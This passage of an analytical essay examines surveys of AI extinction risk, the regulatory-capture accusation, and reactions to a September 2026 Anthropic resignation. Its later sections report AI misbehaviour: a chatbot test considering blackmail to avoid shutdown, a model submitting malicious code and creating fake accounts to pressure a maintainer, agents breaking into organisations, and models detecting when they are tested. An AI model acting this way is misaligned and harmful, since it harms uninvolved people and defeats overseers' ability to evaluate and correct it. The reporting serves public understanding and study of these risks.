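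Like the AI experts, the tournament's experts in other fields were gloomier than superforecasters about the dangers they studied, such as nuclear war, and few of them could profit from that fear. This weakens any claim that AI experts exaggerate because they profit from AI. Experts may be gloomier because people who already consider a danger serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, but they also know more about it.

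About 42 percent of the experts across all fields had attended an effective altruist meet-up, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This fits the idea that members of that community tend to give higher estimates, though attending one meet-up is a weak sign of membership.

Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the tournament, but the superforecasters' figure was much lower than any in the AI Impacts surveys. That is hard to explain if the foundation's money determined the results.

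The organisers have since recruited a panel of experts and superforecasters, which they survey repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists were asked how likely AI was to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2 percent in a slow-progress scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 percent in a rapid-progress scenario, where it can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

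Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people at today's population but could leave billions alive, so it is more likely than extinction. The panel's 10 percent corresponds more closely to the tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity, on which the AI experts' median was 12 percent and the superforecasters' was 2.1 percent. On that comparison, the experts' concern has hardly changed and may have fallen slightly. Comparing the panel's figure with the tournament's 3 percent for extinction could wrongly suggest that their concern had tripled.

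To combine the panel's two figures into one forecast, a reader would need to know how likely rapid progress is. An earlier report from the panel seemed to put the experts' estimate at 23 percent, but the institute had to correct this, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The institute had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would answer 25 percent.

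Superforecasters on the panel also considered serious harm from AI likely. Their median probability that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. In the tournament, superforecasters differed from experts in thinking it much less likely that harm from AI would grow into extinction.

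### People who work on safety

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from existential-risk organisations gave a median estimate of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Half the answers were between 14 and 50 percent. The lowest was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

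This comparison overstates how clear the gap is. The safety leaders estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. They also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, which might not make the future bad. All 59 were guests at a meeting on existential risk, and the figures include only those who let the organisers publish their answers.

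Even so, the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully, and it has appeared before. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reported an earlier survey of people working on long-term AI risk. A reader who had collected many AI risk estimates commented that the survey's were "notably higher" than those in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers.

Most safety leaders would not profit from a law that protected Anthropic, so the regulatory capture theory doesn't explain why their estimates are so high. Many of them depend on foundations that fund work on AI risk, and they might lose that money if the funders stopped worrying about the danger. But their financial interest is hard to separate from their belief in the danger, because nearly everyone in this group has both.

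People who choose to attend a talk can give very high estimates of AI risk without being paid to worry about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of AI Impacts' first question to an audience at Harvard, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. This audience was more worried than the safety leaders. The researchers attributed the difference from AI Impacts' 5 percent partly to self-selection, but also to changed wording, a choice of ranges instead of a free answer, and more than two years of progress in AI.

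Ordinary AI researchers who are more familiar with the arguments also tend to give higher estimates. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, against 5 percent for those who had thought little about them. The paper also reports that 71 percent of the first group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, against 34 percent of the second. The 9 and 5 percent medians are safer to use, because the paper elsewhere gives the first group's median for an extremely bad outcome as 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of the group answered above 10.

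Severin Field, who led the interviews with 25 researchers, had examined familiarity with AI safety ideas more directly in a survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, on why experts disagree about existential risk. They fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Still, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many were concerned without knowing the safety movement's vocabulary.

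### How far the figures can be compared

The table lists the medians. The rows differ in the outcome, the deadline and how the organisers recruited participants, and any of these differences can change the answers.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
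| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through loss of control | None | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or a similar disaster | Not stated by Alexander | 10% or more |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
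| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
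| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 guests at a meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at a Harvard event | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 40–60% |

The most reliable comparisons are between groups that answered the same question in the same survey: industry and academia in 2023, people who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought less about it in 2023, and experts and superforecasters in 2022. The safety leaders and the superforecasters estimated different outcomes, so the gap between their estimates reflects that difference as well as any difference between the groups. The same person could, without contradiction, give a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by AI and a much higher chance of permanent disempowerment from any cause.

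The format of the answer can also greatly affect estimates. In an experiment connected with the tournament, college graduates saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had given a percentage. Grace doubts that AI researchers would behave this way, since someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would probably enter 0 or 1 percent instead of 5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys and adds that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

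Averages also hide how much people in the same position disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 70 percent. Working in industry is therefore almost no guide to a researcher's estimate, though working on AI safety is a much better one. On this evidence, higher estimates are associated with belonging to the safety community and with knowing its ideas, but nobody has yet shown that they are associated with working in the industry.

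### Selection and persuasion

None of this shows that the safety community *causes* high estimates. If 30 of 100 researchers already think the risk is 10 percent and read about AI safety because they are worried, while the other 70 think it is 3 percent and don't bother, the pattern is due purely to selection. If all 100 instead start at 3 percent, and 30 happen to join a reading group, find the arguments convincing and move to 10 percent, it is due purely to persuasion. In both cases, a survey taken afterwards would find 30 well-read people at 10 percent and 70 others at 3 percent, so surveying each person only once can't distinguish selection from persuasion.

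Another belief could also produce the same pattern. A researcher who expects AI to surpass people within ten years has a reason both to read about safety and to give a high estimate, even if the reading doesn't affect the estimate.

The tournament came closer to testing persuasion because participants had months to argue with one another. The two sides barely moved, which suggests that arguments change few minds among people who already hold a view. The result is weaker evidence of how a student would respond to hearing the arguments for the first time, perhaps from friends who all accept them.

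Language models are an unusual source of estimates because they have no financial interest in the answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' first question. The researchers think the answers probably reflect the models' training text, including published polls of experts, and choices developers made in training. People who have read that the median expert estimate is 5 percent may also be influenced by the polls, in which case later surveys would partly measure the influence of earlier ones.

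Neither selection nor persuasion would show that the high estimates are wrong. Doctors who specialise in a rare disease probably chose it because they thought it mattered, and then learned things that other doctors don't know. They may overestimate how common the disease is because they see so many cases, while other doctors may overlook it. Counting patients would show which group is closer to the truth, but estimates of extinction risk can't be checked that way.

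Better studies could at least separate the causes. Researchers could randomly assign people who know little about AI risk to read the best arguments for it, the best arguments against it, or neither, and question them again a year later. To test for an effect of commercial interest, the Forecasting Research Institute could follow members of its panel who join or leave AI companies. If their estimates rose soon after they received shares and fell soon after they sold them, the shares would be a plausible cause. But people don't change jobs at random. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he was alarmed, so his estimates might be high both before and after he resigned, and comparing them would reveal little about the effect of the shares.

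## How the accusation has changed the way estimates are given and received

In September 2026, a warning from inside Anthropic reached far more people than earlier ones had. The man who gave it immediately denied that it was marketing, and his critics disagreed about whether his fear was mistaken, self-serving or both.

### The posts of 8 September

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive story the same day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. His next sentence was "This is not a marketing stunt." He wrote that, if anything, executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press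 but express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, dates this reply to the following day, while Axios dates it to the same night. Both can be right, because Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, when it was still Tuesday in California but already Wednesday in Europe. This timing comes from the posts' identifiers on X, which encode the time.

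Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the general claim without giving a figure. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The figure reported around the world was therefore Hubinger's alone, and it was only a lower limit, so his private estimate could have been 11 percent or 60 percent.

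Hubinger had held this view for years. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) recalls a 2022 talk, given before Claude existed, in which Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that the company was not then worth $965 billion or preparing to sell shares to the public. The share sale therefore can't be the source of Hubinger's belief, though it may have given him a new reason to speak about it.

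On 9 September Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He still owned shares in OpenAI, the other company he had accused, so this answer about his motive was incomplete. Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei may simply have shared Coxon's fears, but his agreement also made it easier for suspicious readers to see a campaign.

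### Critics who disputed the number

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and has helped to build open-weight models, rejected the estimate in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He puts the probability of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", though he thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure do deserve debate. He also writes that Coxon acted with good intentions, and he criticises people who tried to discredit Coxon using personal details and the data attached to his account.

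Lambert does think that working at these companies distorts people's judgement. He and his friends elsewhere find that Anthropic employees in particular "operate with a religious energy". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he is describing social influence, not commercial interest.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport tries to work out what Hubinger meant by "AI". He thinks Hubinger was referring to agents, programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next, carry out the answer and report back the result. Millions of software developers use such agents without anyone fearing for their lives. Newport worries about agents that have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on what they may do, and days to run unsupervised. He compares giving agents such tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a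 dog. He believes Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, though he gives no figures.

This is a useful description of what went wrong in the summer's hacking incidents, but Hubinger's post was about superintelligence, which none of these agents has reached. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, that nobody knows whether such a machine is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to design better successors. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

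If Newport is right, Hubinger's estimate is much too high, whatever Hubinger stands to gain. Newport's argument is therefore a better response to the estimate than any remark about Anthropic's share price. However, an idea's age is not evidence against it, and Newport doesn't explain why models that keep improving at research would not go on to improve themselves.

Lambert expects self-improvement to bring smaller gains than the companies believe. He accepts that models are already superhuman at mathematics and software engineering, but he argues that they lack intuition and creativity, and that people will still have to build the models and decide how to use a company's resources. His objection is easier to test than Newport's because it implies that gains in research speed should be much smaller than gains in the models' scores.

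Newport allows that a commercial motive, OpenAI's interest in selling shares, may have encouraged the reckless experiment that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the more he talked to sources connected to these companies, the more he came to believe that their commitment to futurist ideas was responsible. He thinks the fear of extinction is absurd but believes the people who express it are sincere. He still wants outside intervention to restrain their employers, and suggests that Congress might act.

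### Critics who disputed the motive

In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". He describes a loop in which the company ships the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, and then asks for rules that only a handful of companies can afford. He also points out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause that had made its safety policy famous, arguing that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped alone.

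Yet Trent accepts much of the danger. He says that swarms of agents that can write exploits and hide are a real security problem, and that self-improving AI poses a real control problem. He objects to the remedy, and part of his objection is mistaken. He says that a $100 million training run is trivial for Anthropic and would kill a start-up, and that legislators wrote New York's RAISE Act and similar bills around such thresholds. But a start-up that can't afford the run falls below the threshold and escapes the duties.

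David Sacks disputed the danger, telling CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also disputed the motive, suggesting that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

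Lambert had already offered a less dramatic explanation of the coordination. Coxon had arranged the newspaper exclusive in advance and had probably asked advocacy groups to share his posts, which is normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thinks nobody involved knew how far the posts would spread. This explains the timing that made Sacks suspicious, although Lambert is guessing that Coxon contacted the groups.

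On 14 September, President Trump joined in, calling the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and listing them as a hoax alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Trump's question implies that strong rules would ruin the companies, which conflicts with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Scott Alexander largely agrees that such rules would be against the companies' interests, and concludes that there is no plot. Trump's version shows that suspicion of motive can persist even when the supposed motive changes completely.

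It is well documented that the president and one of his advisers cited the speakers' motives when rejecting a warning about AI, but much less clear that this affected policy. Basu describes the administration's opposition to AI regulation as long-standing, so Trump would probably have resisted new rules even without the accusation. Other Republicans reacted differently. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

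### How audiences treat interested sources

Newton thinks the accusation has had a wide effect. He calls AI companies "flawed messengers" because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture. He can see why the mainstream had mostly dismissed existential risk as fantasy. This is plausible, but people also dismiss dangers because they seem remote or resemble films.

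The reach of Coxon's posts shows at least that the accusation doesn't stop a warning from spreading. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's announcement on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Critics could have made the same accusation about all three men's employers, so it can't explain the difference.

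The shares that Coxon gave up cannot explain why his posts spread so widely. The posts had already passed 115 million views when Axios reported that he had left before his shares vested, and Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic, drew another 41 million. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March and people were ready to hear bad news about AI. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* (2026) argues that giving up the shares made "a simple motive-based rebuttal harder to use", which is probably true of the later debate.

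He also warns that a claim can spread widely without being true. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for the process by which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. The accusation of regulatory capture can spread in this way. Someone who has heard it from LeCun, Sacks and a dozen podcasts may feel that the evidence for it has grown, even though they have only heard it repeated.

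To find out whether people believed the warning, and whether they would have believed it more from someone else, researchers have to vary the source and keep the message the same, because views don't measure belief. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 answered. The trials had high, medium or low scientific rigour. The researchers randomly listed each trial's funder as a drug company or the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or left the funding out.

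The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after one of medium rigour. But when a company had funded the trial, those odds were about a third lower than when the summary did not mention funding, and about half what they were when the NIH had paid. The reduction was similar at every level of rigour, including the highest.

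Some discount was reasonable, since reviews of real trials have found that company-funded ones favour the company's product more often than others do. The journal's editor nonetheless objected in an editorial, *Believe the Data*, that readers should judge a trial by its design. Unlike the doctors, Hubinger's readers had no design to judge, only a number and a job title, so his employer could be expected to matter more.

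The result may not carry over directly to AI. A drug company that reports success is praising its product, while Hubinger said his company's product might kill everyone. His statement is closer to a drug company reporting a fatal side effect, which doctors might believe more readily because it seems to hurt the company. Whether people discount an AI company's warning probably depends on whether they have heard that fear helps the company sell its products or influence regulation. An experiment could test this by attributing the same estimate to a company researcher, a professor or a government scientist, and telling half the readers about the accusation first.

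Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public directly, in 2025 or 2026, whether AI companies exaggerate the danger, but they have asked about trust. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This figure can't show how many people accept the accusation, because someone in that majority might think the companies' warnings are hype or might equally think, as Coxon did, that the warnings are true and the companies are reckless for carrying on.

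### Warnings without a number

The accusation's clearest documented effect is on what people say when they give a warning. In the posts announcing his resignation, Coxon denied that he was marketing anything, and the next day he gave an interview about his shares. Reporters now raise the charge themselves. Axios told readers that critics accuse the companies of hyping their products to raise valuations and win favourable rules. It then argued that ignoring people who see unreleased models would be reckless, but admitted that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

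Coxon was less persuasive when the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he replied that people only had to look at the chief executives' public statements. Those statements show that his fear is not eccentric, but they are unlikely to convince anyone who suspects the executives of exaggerating.

Some advocates avoid probabilities altogether. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, practised explaining his work to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. At an event for video makers in Berkeley, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, he said he tries to say "I think we might all die" instead of using the field's jargon, which he says outsiders don't understand. This wording also gives critics no figure to attack, but nothing suggests that he chose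 it for that reason.

Other advocates have had someone else deliver the message. ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme, although Green leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us. Creators like Green have no stake in Anthropic's rules, but paying them invites the complaint that advocates have bought the alarm.

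People outside the AI companies can also exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about a test in which an Anthropic chatbot considered blackmail to keep people from switching it off. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Anthropic supplied the research, but Spartz chose the more frightening title, and his channel gained the audience.

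A warning's credibility now also depends partly on the speaker's distance from the companies. Kokotajlo worries that some advocates are too close to the companies, but insists that they do not raise the alarm to help those companies. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and he has talked of becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditing body. Someone who becomes independent in this way gives up one financial interest but can gain another, since a commentator known for a frightening prediction may need people to stay frightened. The public also loses out, because someone who leaves a company soon loses sight of its newest models.

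### Evidence from bodies that sell no AI

One way around the problem is to rely less on anyone's word. For his investigation, Hawley asked for details of what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, which he could pursue without deciding how likely extinction was. Newton reports that the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic said it had hired the evaluation group METR to investigate incidents in which the company's models had broken into at least three organisations. An evaluator hired by the company can still be suspected of bias, and Sacks soon questioned METR's independence.

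The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that sells no AI. In October 2026 it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of a test that went wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

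The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The improvement is therefore hard to interpret, since a model might behave well because it has detected the test.

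Coxon told Axios in September that models knowing they were being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Readers then had only his word for it, and he had just left one AI company and owned shares in another. Within a month, a public body had reported the same kind of behaviour from its own experiments. Anthropic's assessment of the incident agreed that the model had behaved badly and called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a description unlikely to help the company persuade businesses to trust its product.

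The institute has interests of its own. It had let a model act on a real project, so it had reason to blame the model rather than itself for the failure. It also needs the companies' cooperation to test their models early, and it exists because of concern about AI. But a critic can examine the conditions of the test and ask for it to be repeated, which nobody can do with Hubinger's 10 percent estimate.

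The accusation may have encouraged this turn to outside evidence, but its influence is hard to establish. The British government set up the institute in 2023, and the institute had to explain the July incident whatever anyone thought of Anthropic's motives. The summer's hacking incidents also gave legislators and companies a strong reason, apart from the accusation, to want investigators. The replays measure how often a model attacks a software project under particular conditions, so a forecaster estimating the probability that AI kills everyone still has to judge how much more capable the models will become and whether anyone will correct the fault first.
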